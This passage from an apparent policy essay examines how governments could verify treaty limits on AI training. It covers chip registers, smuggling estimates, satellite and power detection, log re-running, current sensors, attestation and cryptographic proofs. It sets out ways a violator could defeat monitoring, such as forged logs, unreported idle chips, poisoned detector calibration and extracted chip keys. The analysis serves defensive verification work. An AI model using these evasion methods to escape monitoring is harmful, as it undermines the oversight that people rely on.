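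| Satellites | They could show test ranges, guarded compounds and construction | They could not show what a building was for |

The sources worked best in combination, since an accused government could more easily explain away any one of them alone. Pasechnik could tell Western governments which institutes to ask about, and UNSCOM's inspectors knew from import records what to look for inside the plants.

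Insiders were decisive in exposing the Soviet programme, but they were extremely rare. If Biopreparat had 30,000 staff for 18 years, they worked about 540,000 person-years before one of them defected. A secret AI project with 500 staff and a six-month training run would involve only 250 person-years. At the Soviet rate, the chance of a defection during the run is about one in 2,000. The true rate was probably higher, because Biopreparat started with fewer staff. Employees of a private company in an open society would also be far more likely to talk, since the Soviet Union guarded its borders and punished leaks severely. But a government that ran its AI project like Biopreparat could reasonably expect to finish a training run before any insider exposed it.

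### The programmes nobody has found

These cases may give too favourable a picture of detection, because historians can study only the programmes they know about. Suppose ten states started secret programmes in the same year, and each programme had a 5% chance of exposure every year. After 20 years, outsiders would probably know about six of them. Those six would have stayed hidden for about nine years on average, so a historian might conclude that such programmes stay secret for about nine years, when the true average at that rate of exposure would be 20 years.

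The known cases are also unusual in that outsiders learned most about the Soviet programme after the state collapsed, about Iraq's after the country lost a war, and about South Africa's after a change of government. A stable state that kept its scientists loyal and bought its supplies at home might have hidden a similar programme for much longer, but nobody knows whether any did.

The same problem affects false alarms. People learned that the claims about Iraq were wrong because an occupying army could search the whole country. Other accusations may also be wrong, but nobody has been able to test them this way.

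The State Department (2025) assessed that Russia and North Korea both have offensive biological weapons programmes and are violating the treaty. It believes Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it. Its public evidence includes costly renovation at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad, where Soviet scientists worked on weapons, and the fact that Russia has never listed any of its military biological sites in its yearly reports. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Russia maintains that the Soviet Union never had an offensive programme, which contradicts Yeltsin's admission. North Korea has filed only one report, in 1990, in which it said it had nothing to declare.

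The department's findings on China and Iran are more cautious. It says that Chinese military institutions have done research on toxins that raises concerns, and that it cannot tell whether China eliminated an older weapons programme, which the department believes ran until at least the late 1980s. China says it has never had an active programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*. The department says that Iran has not abandoned its intention to do offensive research, but admits that it finds some of Iran's permitted medical and defensive work hard to distinguish from work the treaty would forbid. It doesn't know whether Iran's leaders have given an order to keep the weapons option open.

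The department published these findings without most of the intelligence behind them, so outsiders must largely take them on trust. The accusation against Russia has the best public support, because the Soviet programme is well documented and its military laboratories were never opened to outsiders. But renovating a laboratory is ambiguous evidence, as Al Hakam's fermenters were before anyone had counted the growth media. An inspection could help settle the question, but Russia would have to agree to one.

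## Finding undeclared AI computing

The Soviet Union could hide weapons work inside ordinary biology institutes because much of it needed only a few rooms and common equipment. A secret project to train a frontier AI model currently needs thousands of specialised chips, a building to hold them, as much electricity as a small town, cooling equipment, and people to install and repair everything. Outsiders can see some of this from the street or from space. How much they can see depends mainly on the project's size, and the size a violator needs is falling.

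### How large a hidden project must be

The length of a training run depends on how many operations it needs and how fast the chips work:

time = operations / (number of chips × useful operations per second per chip)

Nvidia's H100 chip, which specialists use as a unit of computing power, sustains about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 289 days on 10,000 H100s and about 495 years on 16. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the same capability takes 1/36 as much computing after two years, and the times fall to about 8 days and 14 years.

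The table again allows 1.4 kilowatts per chip, about half of which goes to the H100 itself.

| H100 chips | Time for 10^26 operations | Time for the same ability two years later | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 19 hours | 140 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 8 days | 14 megawatts |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 80 days | 1.4 megawatts |
| 100 | 79 years | 2.2 years | 140 kilowatts |
| 16 | 495 years | 14 years | 22 kilowatts |

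A government that wanted to finish such a run within a year would need about 8,000 chips and 11 megawatts today. Two years later it might need only about 220 chips, which fit in one room and draw some 300 kilowatts. Hiding them would be about as easy as hiding a small weapons laboratory. The estimate of 220 chips is uncertain because many efficiency gains help small runs less than large ones. It also assumes that the government would be content with today's AI abilities, since matching the frontier of that time would still require a large cluster.

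### Counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than relying on searches for secret data centres, partly because so few companies make them. The method is the one that exposed Iraq's missing growth media, a material balance:

missing chips = chips made − chips destroyed − chips located

Factories can supply the first number, and inspectors who watch owners scrap old chips can supply the second. Inspectors can get the third by visiting each declared data centre, checking its chips against the owner's register, and installing cameras to detect any chips being removed later. Scher and Thiergart think these visits could start immediately if governments allowed them.

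Inspectors may eventually be able to verify where a chip is without visiting it. A server at a known location would send the chip a message and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds must come from less than 300 kilometres away. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Owners of existing chips would also have to install new software, which a violator could refuse to do.

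New chips are easier to account for than existing ones. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out that only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only one, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. They think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier chips. Governments that agreed to cooperate could therefore follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre.

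Finding the chips that companies have already sold is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Researchers could link 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them, which leaves

20.2 − 15.7 = 4.5 million

Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million of these to China and the rest to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, but that about a million chips would still be unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the stock to specific buildings, although it had looked only for the largest buildings.

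A chip balance would have to be far more precise than the Iraqi one. Inspectors in Iraq had to notice that nearly half of the growth media was missing. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would contain only 0.05% of the world's stock, so a register that covered 99.9% of all chips could miss enough for two such clusters. Chips are easier to count than powder, but owners lose them, scrap them and keep poor records, and a violator can blame any gap on such problems.

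### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smuggling has made it harder to account for chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. A secret project would need less than 2% of these chips to have the equivalent of 10,000 H100s.

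The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI added up the cases in indictments and news investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then allowed for false allegations and assumed that the authorities and journalists had detected about a quarter of all diversion, a share influenced by evidence on tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gave 530,000. A separate calculation, based on the number of dealers in China and how much each sells, gave about 700,000. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both methods rely heavily on guesses about what investigators didn't see.

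One of the cases is itself a small chip balance. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 would fill five clusters of 10,000. It may have an innocent explanation, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit trade, describes the company's ownership as opaque, which makes it hard to establish who would have to account for the chips.

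Suppliers' checks can fail as well. A broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was so large that Nvidia sent staff to inspect the installation, yet Epoch AI counts those chips among the smuggled ones. The staff were checking that the equipment worked properly, and a supplier with that aim may not ask where it will go next.

Analysts can also compare a country's chips with its apparent need for them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates how many chips China has obtained by any route, and a companion article estimates how many Chinese companies need to train and run their models. If the first total were much larger than the second, foreign governments would have reason to ask how the surplus chips were being used. But smuggling estimates differ by hundreds of thousands of chips, so the comparison would not reveal a cluster of 10,000.

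### A register of every cluster above 16 chips

The most detailed plan for closing these gaps is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It would require governments to place every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

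Each government would submit a register of its chips within 120 days, listing their location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until the treaty's technical body had overseen its destruction, so a government could not account for missing chips by saying it had destroyed them in private, as Iraq said of its weapons.

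Officials would register the largest clusters first. They would aim to cover those above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. This order makes sense because large clusters can finish a forbidden run soonest and contain most of the chips. But it gives owners of small clusters a long time to hide them.

The draft pairs the 16-chip limit with a ban on training above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. MIRI calculates that 16 chips would need two years to reach 10^24, assuming fast, low-precision arithmetic. At the slower rate in the table above, they would need about five years. But the draft also bans training existing models further with more than 10^23 operations, because many of those models are already public and anyone can build on them. Sixteen chips could reach that limit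 in about two and a half months at MIRI's rate, or six months at the slower one. A violator could therefore break this second ban with a cluster small enough to stay off the register.

Efficiency gains would undermine the main ban too. If they continued at sixfold a year, by the fourth year 16 chips could take about five months to train a model as capable as one trained today with 10^26 operations. The draft therefore also forbids research into better training methods. Enforcing this would mean finding small projects, since a few researchers with a modest number of chips can do useful work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such a ban, including some aimed at covert projects.

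### Looking for buildings and power

If some chips are missing from the balance, verifiers have to search for where they might be. Published proposals suggest similar methods. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues listed satellites, aircraft, electricity data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. In 2025, Harack and colleagues at Oxford and, separately, Baker and colleagues also listed satellites, aircraft and whistleblowers, and added interviews and human intelligence. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that two had no method for finding hidden chips. None of the eight assessed whether its methods would still work on smaller targets.

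Analysts who study satellite images look mainly for cooling equipment, because almost all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat. Ten thousand H100 chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but they need rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so this equipment is unusual beside a small building. A thousand chips need only the kind of chillers that hospitals and hotels use, and a hundred fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

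Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below that size. The test was too small to establish the smallest site that satellites could find, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. But the cooling equipment is a physical reason to expect detection to become difficult somewhere between 10,000 chips and 1,000.

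Searchers who have only public information can easily miss even large sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a dataset of more than 500 large AI systems worldwide, compiled from public data. By the paper's estimate, the dataset covers only 10–20% of the systems that existed, even though most of the owners were presumably not trying to hide anything.

A government trying to hide a data centre might build it underground or under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed is technically feasible but would be very hard to run, because large training runs need frequent hands-on repairs. Satellites would rarely detect its heat, though underwater microphones might pick up its noise. An underground site would be much easier to maintain and its construction easier to disguise,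 but it may be easier to detect once finished. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that verifiers could not rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

Electricity records can also help inspectors find data centres, because a data centre's demand is high and nearly constant, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories have a similar pattern of demand, and the United States alone had 137 known mines. Even so, there are few enough candidate sites to check in person. Twenty teams each visiting five sites a week could check 2,000 sites in 20 weeks. MIRI's draft suggests sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter to make sure nobody has converted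 it into a data centre.

This approach fails for small clusters because a hundred chips use about as much power as a medium-sized business, and there are millions of those. It also depends on electricity companies sharing their records, and a government with a secret project may control those companies. Foreign analysts could still look for large power lines in satellite images, but a site that generated its own electricity might not need them.

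### People who know

A large cluster involves builders, electricians, cooling technicians and sales staff as well as the engineers who train the model. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as one of the few methods that governments could set up now without new technology. How well these programmes would work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. Interviews with staff have a similar weakness because some people lie well.

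The chance that someone exposes a project depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each person who knew had a 0.1% chance of reporting the project in a year, a project known to 500 people would have a 39% chance of exposure in that year. One known to 50 people that lasted three months would have a chance of about 1%. The 0.1% is invented, and it is hundreds of times the rate at which Biopreparat's staff defected. As AI systems take over more of the work of engineers, a project may need fewer people who could report it.

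Intelligence agencies can recruit insiders, intercept messages and break into computers without the other government's permission. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing unilaterally. But Baker and colleagues note that outsiders find evidence gathered this way hard to verify. A third country might be unable to tell a well-founded accusation from one like Powell's against Iraq.

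MIRI's researchers have rated how useful each method would be for checking another country's compliance:

| Method | 10,000 chips or more | 1,000 chips | 100 chips | 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' records | High | High | High | High |
| Inspections | High | High | High | Some |
| Satellites and aircraft | High | Some | Little | Little |
| Power data | High | Little | Little | Little |
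| Human intelligence and interviews | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| Whistleblowers | High | High | High | High |

The ratings for satellites and power data agree with Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis. The whistleblower rating looks too generous for small clusters, since two or three trusted people could run 16 chips. Inspections are also less useful for finding undeclared clusters than the table suggests, because inspectors first need to know which building to enter.

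### How weak signals add up

Several unreliable methods can work well together. If three independent channels each have a 20% chance of catching a hidden site in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.8^3 ≈ 49%

in one year, and

1 − 0.8^9 ≈ 87%

in three. The search can begin before the training does, because a violator first has to gather the chips and prepare a building. A project that takes two years from the first purchase to the finished model would have about a 74% chance of exposure, even if the training itself took only a few weeks. If a government already had the chips and an unremarkable building, and needed only 80 days, the chance would fall to about 14%.

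Clues can also reinforce each other at a single site. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that a warehouse hides a cluster. Analysts then find that it has unusual cooling equipment, that its owner bought networking gear through a shell company, and that a former employee has described rooms full of servers. If each clue is ten times as likely at a warehouse with a hidden cluster as at one without, and the clues are independent, the three together raise the chance to about 50%, which would be ample reason to ask for an inspection.

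But the channels are unlikely to be independent. A government careful enough to fool satellites will probably also choose its staff carefully and hide its purchases. A real factory on the same site can serve as cover against several methods at once, because it would explain the power, the cooling and the building. Any site that uses a lot of power also needs a lot of cooling, so detecting both adds little to detecting one.

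Suppose half of all violators are careless and half are careful, and each channel has a 35% chance a year of catching a careless violator and a 5% chance of catching a careful one. The average is still 20%, but over three years the three channels would catch only 67% of violators instead of 87%. They would catch only 37% of the careful ones, who pose the greatest threat to a treaty.

### Training spread over many sites

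A violator could also divide the chips among many small sites and connect them. Developers usually keep chips close together because training depends on fast data exchange, but newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer and exchange less data. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. This is another reason they prefer to track chips.

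Spreading out the chips makes each site less conspicuous but gives investigators more sites to find. Ten thousand chips in groups of 16 would need 625 sites. If each site had a 0.5% chance of being discovered in a year, the chance that investigators found at least one would be about 96%. At 0.1% per site, it would be about 46%. A violator therefore gains from spreading out only if the risk at each site falls faster than the number of sites rises. Investigators who found one group of 16 chips might mistake it for a minor breach and miss the other 624 sites.

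### Estimates of success

Nobody has good data on how often verifiers would catch a covert AI project, because no government has yet tried to find one under a treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten say that what intelligence agencies could achieve by combining all their methods is hard to estimate from public information. The closest available figure is Epoch AI's 25% detection rate, but that is an assumption about smuggled chips. It may not apply to a secret state project, which doesn't have to advertise to customers as smugglers do.

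The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a more optimistic estimate in Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to control AI together. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed to the scenario, the group thinks the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips by finding most in giant data centres and tracing the rest through customer records. The group calculates that a secret project with the other 1.5% would take more than a decade to reach an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly produce much more capable successors, and to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

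That may be good enough for Plan A, because its main concern is a project that overtakes everyone else. It would not be enough for a treaty meant to prevent any secret training run of 10^26 operations. Today, 1.5% of the stock is about 300,000 chips. If they were H100s working together, they could finish such a run in about ten days.

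## Checking what declared computers are doing

Even if governments located 98.5% of existing chips, as the AI Futures Project thinks possible, inspectors would still have to find out what those chips are doing.

The operator of a declared site can lie about a job, for example by recording a training run as customer service, or leave a job out of the records. Checking the records can expose a false entry but not an unrecorded job, so verifiers also need a way to account for every chip's time.

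### Re-running a sample of the work

The operator logs each job's model, input, output, chips and running time. It gives the verifier a hash of each record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the record. The verifier then picks some records at random and repeats those jobs on a machine that both sides trust. For a training run, the operator saves copies of the weights at intervals and logs the data it used in between. The verifier repeats the training from one saved copy to the next and compares the results.

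Checking a small share of the records is enough to catch a large lie. If an operator forges 300 records and the verifier checks 1% of all records at random, the chance of catching at least one forgery is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The chance of catching an operator depends on how many records it forged and hardly at all on how many honest ones there are. An operator that forged only 30 would have a 26% chance of being caught.

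Hiding a large training run would require falsifying so many records that a verifier could catch it by checking a small fraction of them. If each record covers one hour on one H100, hiding a run of 10^24 operations, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would allow, would require about 694,000 false records. A verifier who checked one record in 100,000 would have a 99.9% chance of finding at least one of them. The distillation run from the earlier example, at 1.8 × 10^21 operations, would require only 1,250 false records. Checking one record in 100,000 would catch it only about 1% of the time, but checking one in 100 would almost certainly catch it.

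This arithmetic holds only if the verifier chooses the sample after receiving the hashes, since an operator that knew the choice in advance would forge only the other records. False records must also fail the test, which is hard to ensure because the same model can give slightly different numbers when it runs twice. Chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, which changes with how many requests they are handling. Engineers can keep the order constant. Thinking Machines Lab lost about 20% of its speed doing so in 2025, but DeepSeek has since reported very little loss. If verifiers tolerate small differences instead, a cheating operator can hide a little within that tolerance.

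The most important assumption is that every job has a record, because no sample of the log can include a job that the operator never logged. An operator that reported 7% of a 10,000-chip cluster as idle could secretly train on those 700 chips and reach 10^24 operations in about 41 days, while every record in its log was true. The verifier has to add up the hours in the log, compare them with the hours the chips were available, and find independent evidence that the idle chips were idle. The operator could also pad its records by logging ten hours for a job that took eight, but repeating the job on the same type of chip would expose that.

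Re-running 1% of the work takes about 1% of the original computing, which makes it one of the least compute-intensive checks available. But the trusted machine that does the re-running has to hold the operator's model weights, so the operator will probably insist on keeping the machine in its own building.

### Slowing the links between chips

MIRI's draft also proposes limits on how fast chips may exchange data. In ordinary large-scale training, groups of chips work on different data, then combine their proposed changes to the weights before the next step. For a model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each, every group sends out about a terabyte at each step, whereas a customer's question and answer take up a few kilobytes.

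Suppose inspectors limited the link out of each group to 100 megabits a second, roughly the speed of a home internet connection. Sending one terabyte would take about 22 hours, so a training run that had to send that much at each of 10,000 steps would take 25 years. A group that produced 10,000 tokens a second for customers would send out about 40 kilobytes of text a second, less than 1% of the link's capacity. Inspectors could enforce the limit by examining cables and switches, without seeing any of the data.

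The limit works less well against newer training methods that exchange data less often. If the groups combined their changes once every 500 steps, the same run would need 20 exchanges, taking about 18 days in total. Compressing the data to a quarter of its size would cut that to under five days. These shortcuts may make the model somewhat worse, but probably not enough to stop a determined violator.

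A slow link between groups also does not restrict training inside a single group, and each group has to be large enough to run a big model. A group of 64 H100s could perform about 2 × 10^23 operations in three months. That is a fifth of the draft's limit for new models, but twice its limit for further training of existing ones.

### Sensors outside the chip

Training and inference use a chip in different patterns. Training repeats the same cycle with every update of the weights. During inference, the chip first processes the prompt, then generates the answer token by token. These patterns show up in the current the chip draws, which a verifier can measure with a sensor on the power cable, without trusting the operator's software.

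One approach is to teach a program to recognise training from labelled examples. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) did this in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, using five-second recordings of one chip's current. The program distinguished training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on families of models it had not seen before. It did worse when operators disguised their training in a way it hadn't seen, which is worrying because a violator can keep inventing disguises. When the disguise was a light form of fine-tuning diluted with other work, the program caught between 48% and 88% of this training, although a second test that looked for each update of the weights raised this to at least 98%.

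In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), Tom Kimpson, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, taught a detector to recognize only permitted work and flag everything else, rather than to recognize violations. A violator then has to make training look like one of the declared jobs, which is harder than making it look unlike ordinary training.

Kimpson clamped a current sensor around the supply cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The permitted work was reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. The forbidden work was training, either undisguised or hidden in one of five ways:

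- alternating between training and inference
- running both at the same time
- varying the timing of the training steps
- padding the steps
- lowering the chip's power limit

The detector examined the current in five-second windows. For every disguise, it flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, even though it had not learned from any of them.

Kimpson also ran the detector as a continuous alarm, which sounded when three out of five successive windows looked wrong. One day's recordings included 188 usable episodes of training hidden among inference, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The alarm caught all of them. It was already on when 47 of them began, and the median delay for the other 141 was three seconds. All the episodes used the alternating disguise, so the continuous test didn't cover the other four disguises.

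In 8.8 hours of permitted work the alarm sounded falsely once. That seems excellent for one chip, but a verifier might have to watch 10,000:

10,000 / 8.8 ≈ 1,100 false alarms an hour

With only one false alarm, the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 30 to 6,300 an hour. The chip was also idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, including when the false alarm sounded. The detector monitored inference for less than half an hour and raised no false alarms in that time. Kimpson calculates that the true rate during inference could still be as high as 6.3 an hour on each chip. For 10,000 busy chips, that would be 63,000 an hour.

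Verifiers could cope with many false alarms if the alarms came at random. If there were 1,100 an hour and each lasted ten seconds, about three chips would be giving false alarms at any moment, so a forbidden run on 1,000 chips would stand out. But a new version of the operator's software could easily change the current on every chip at once and set off thousands of false alarms.

The more serious weakness is in the recordings the detector learns from. Kimpson used one set of recordings to teach the detector what permitted work looks like and another to set the threshold for an alarm. When both sets lacked idle time, which is permitted, the failure was obvious because the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. When only the first set lacked it, the idle time in the second set pushed the threshold so high that the detector missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no false alarms,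 so it appeared to be working perfectly.

An operator could deliberately cause a silent failure by training while inspectors make the recordings used to set the detector's threshold. Adding 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to about 28 minutes of these recordings completely hid the best-disguised run. The detector still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training, so inspectors who tested it with an obvious example would have found nothing wrong.

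Inspectors would therefore have to control what runs on the chip during the recordings, repeat the recordings over several days because permitted work varies, and test the detector with well-disguised training. When Kimpson used short recordings from a single day, the detector flagged 29% of ordinary inference on other days. A company that serves dozens of models and updates them often would constantly need new recordings, and nobody has measured how much work that would be.

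An alarm also shows only that the chip did something undeclared. The detector reacted to non-AI computing as strongly as to training, and it would react the same way if an honest engineer ran an unlisted test. Kimpson compares this to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an inquiry but does not establish guilt.

The experiment used one chip and a model with 168 million weights, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. The disguises did not adapt to the detector, although a government's would, and they did not include the diluted fine-tuning that had been the most difficult case in earlier work. The experiment is good evidence that electrical current carries enough information to tell hidden training from declared work in a laboratory, but weak evidence about a data centre whose operator has months to practise hiding it.

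### Security features on the chip

The software on a chip can also be checked through a method called attestation. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the chip starts up, it computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with the key. An outside verifier who knows the manufacturer's public key can check that a genuine chip produced the signature and that it loaded the approved software. If that software keeps an accurate log, the verifier can trust the log as well.

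Cloud companies already use attestation to reassure customers that nobody has tampered with a rented machine. In arms control, however, the suspected cheat owns the building and can take the chip apart. noze's technical article *Cryptographic proofs over inference* points out that the manufacturer's security guarantees for the H100 exclude sophisticated physical attacks. A government with a good electronics laboratory might extract one chip's key and use it to sign whatever it liked. Seals, cameras and surprise visits would make this riskier, but verification would then depend on inspectors as well as the chip.

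Existing chips can attest only to what their designers planned for. They would need new features to count their own training operations or to block fast data exchange without a licence. Experts disagree widely about the cost, mostly because they disagree about whether such features could survive an attack by a state that owns the chips. Even if engineers succeeded, the millions of chips already sold would lack these features.

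### Cryptographic proofs

A verifier can check a computation mathematically without trusting the machine or seeing the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that proves a particular model produced a particular answer. The company suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

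The provider first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that matches only one set of weights. After the model answers a question, the provider's computer encodes every arithmetic step so that one wrong step would corrupt a large part of the encoding. The verifier then checks a few places in the encoding that the provider could not predict. If they are consistent, the chance that the provider faked the answer is negligible, and the verifier has learned nothing about the weights.

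Anthropic and its collaborators tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a public model with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of them active for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one H100 can prove about 110 tokens a second, and that the proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes and takes an ordinary processor about 17 seconds to check. It also reports that the commitment takes 39 minutes to make and then serves about 16 million requests.

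Proving an answer takes far more computing than producing it. FlashProve used about 72 times as much computing on average as a standard system serving the same model, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load. This is still a large improvement on the best comparable proofs, which *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* described in February 2026 as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference.

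Providers could reduce the cost by proving only a random sample of answers, which the verifier would choose after the provider had committed to all of them. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, gives a rounded range of 70 to 95 times the cost of the answer. Proving 1% of answers would then add

0.01 × 70 = 0.70 to 0.01 × 95 = 0.95

or 70% to 95%, to the provider's computing bill. A service that needs 10,000 chips to answer its customers would need another 7,000 to 9,500 to prove one answer in a hundred. Re-running the same sample would take about 100. Proving one answer in 1,000 would take 700 to 950 extra chips, but the provider would have to fake about 3,000 answers before the chance of catching it reached 95%.

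The verifier's workload is more manageable. A service with a billion requests a day would produce 10 million proofs a day at a 1% sample, or about 190 terabytes. Checking each proof takes 21 seconds on a single processor thread, so roughly 2,400 threads, or about a hundred ordinary servers, could keep up.

Proofs are therefore worth the overhead mainly where the operator refuses to let anyone else run its model. They also don't detect unrecorded work. Razzaq says the uses Anthropic proposes include confirming that hardware only serves inference, but a proof shows only that one answer came from one model. A provider could prove every answer it gave and still use the same hardware at other times to train a forbidden model.

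FlashProve also handles only requests of up to 1,024 tokens, about two pages, while an AI agent that writes software may go through hundreds of thousands. The team proved the protocol's security in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. But according to Pogorelec, the paper, the Lean version and the working code might not match exactly, so somebody has to compare them by hand. Outsiders can do that because the code is public. When noze examined a rival system called Attestable in August 2026, outsiders could not re-run its published speed tests.

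### Disclosing how a company uses its computing

The methods so far check individual jobs. Enforcing a rule on research computing, like the one Tadepalli favours, requires knowing how much of a company's total computing goes into making AI more capable. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly publish this figure and let independent auditors check it. Auditors would have to confirm that the company uses the computing they can see as it claims, and that it has no other computing.

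Lifland argues that nearly every plan to slow AI down needs such disclosures, even plans that never mention computing. For example, if a law made companies wait before using a new model internally, a company could break it by running the model on chips the auditors didn't know about.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a system in which a company logs the chip type and hours used for every job. For research, the company also records who started the job, the code and data, and any further jobs or AI agents the job launched. For inference, it records the model, the number of tokens and whether the answers later feed into training. It also keeps the text of the exchange unless the customer's contract forbids it. Without that text, auditors have much less information to check.

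The company then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and uses AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into work that improves capabilities and work that doesn't. In one example, 64% of computing goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers, 4% to checking for misuse, 4% to other research, and 7% is idle. The company might publish these figures every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it says do not improve capabilities.

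The hardest part is deciding which jobs count as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen include any work with a positive effect on capabilities, even safety research that also makes models more useful, and they admit that a crisp definition is hard to give. A company under a cap would have a strong incentive to call borderline projects safety work. Dean and Larsen worry particularly about this mislabeling and about research on outside computers, because a company can gradually start doing either without anyone deciding to lie. They want the disclosures to carry legal liability, like financial statements, partly so that chief executives would check their own staff more carefully.

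The scheme's designers analysed possible attacks and concluded that the basic version is "not sufficiently robust to verify an AI slowdown", since a slowdown would give companies a strong motive to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even during a slowdown. No auditor has tried this at an AI company, so the 6% is the designers' forecast.

Whether a 6% error is good enough depends on the rule. In their blog version of the proposal (2026), Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. If the error means 6% of a company's total computing, a company that cheats could use 21% under a 15% cap, or 1.4 times its allowance. In the formula Tadepalli uses, where progress depends on computing to the power of 0.45, that would speed up its research by about 16%,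 so the cap would still achieve most of the intended slowdown.

The same error would ruin a ban on large training runs. For a company with the equivalent of a million H100s, 6% is 60,000 chips, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about 48 days.

### Verifying inference only, or training too

Researchers disagree about which kind of verification to concentrate on. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes two kinds. Inference-only verification would confirm that monitored chips do nothing except run permitted models, which would support a worldwide pause on training. Training verification would confirm that a training run follows agreed rules, such as a size limit. It is technically harder but would let some training continue. AI 2040, the project that includes Plan A, recommends starting with inference only and adding verified training later.

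Verifying that a data centre runs only inference is easier because the list of permitted work is short. Kimpson's detector suits this task well because it treats anything undeclared as suspicious. All training would be forbidden, so an auditor would not have to decide whether a research project improves capabilities. Slow links between chips would also do little harm to a data centre that never trains.

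But training and inference overlap. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its training time attempting tasks, and the chips are running inference while it does. A developer could also run a permitted model at a monitored site and use its answers to train a student model on a small hidden cluster. The monitored site would pass every check, so verifiers would need to know where the answers went as well as which model produced them.

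Lui warns against relying mostly on inference-only methods, though she does not want researchers to abandon them or rush into training verification. Most existing rules allow training, which is one good reason for caution. The thresholds in European and Californian law sort training runs by size, so a tool that can only confirm the absence of training cannot help enforce them. A total pause on training would also stop developers from retraining models to fix flaws and from doing safety research that involves training. Governments would probably struggle to sustain such a pause for long.

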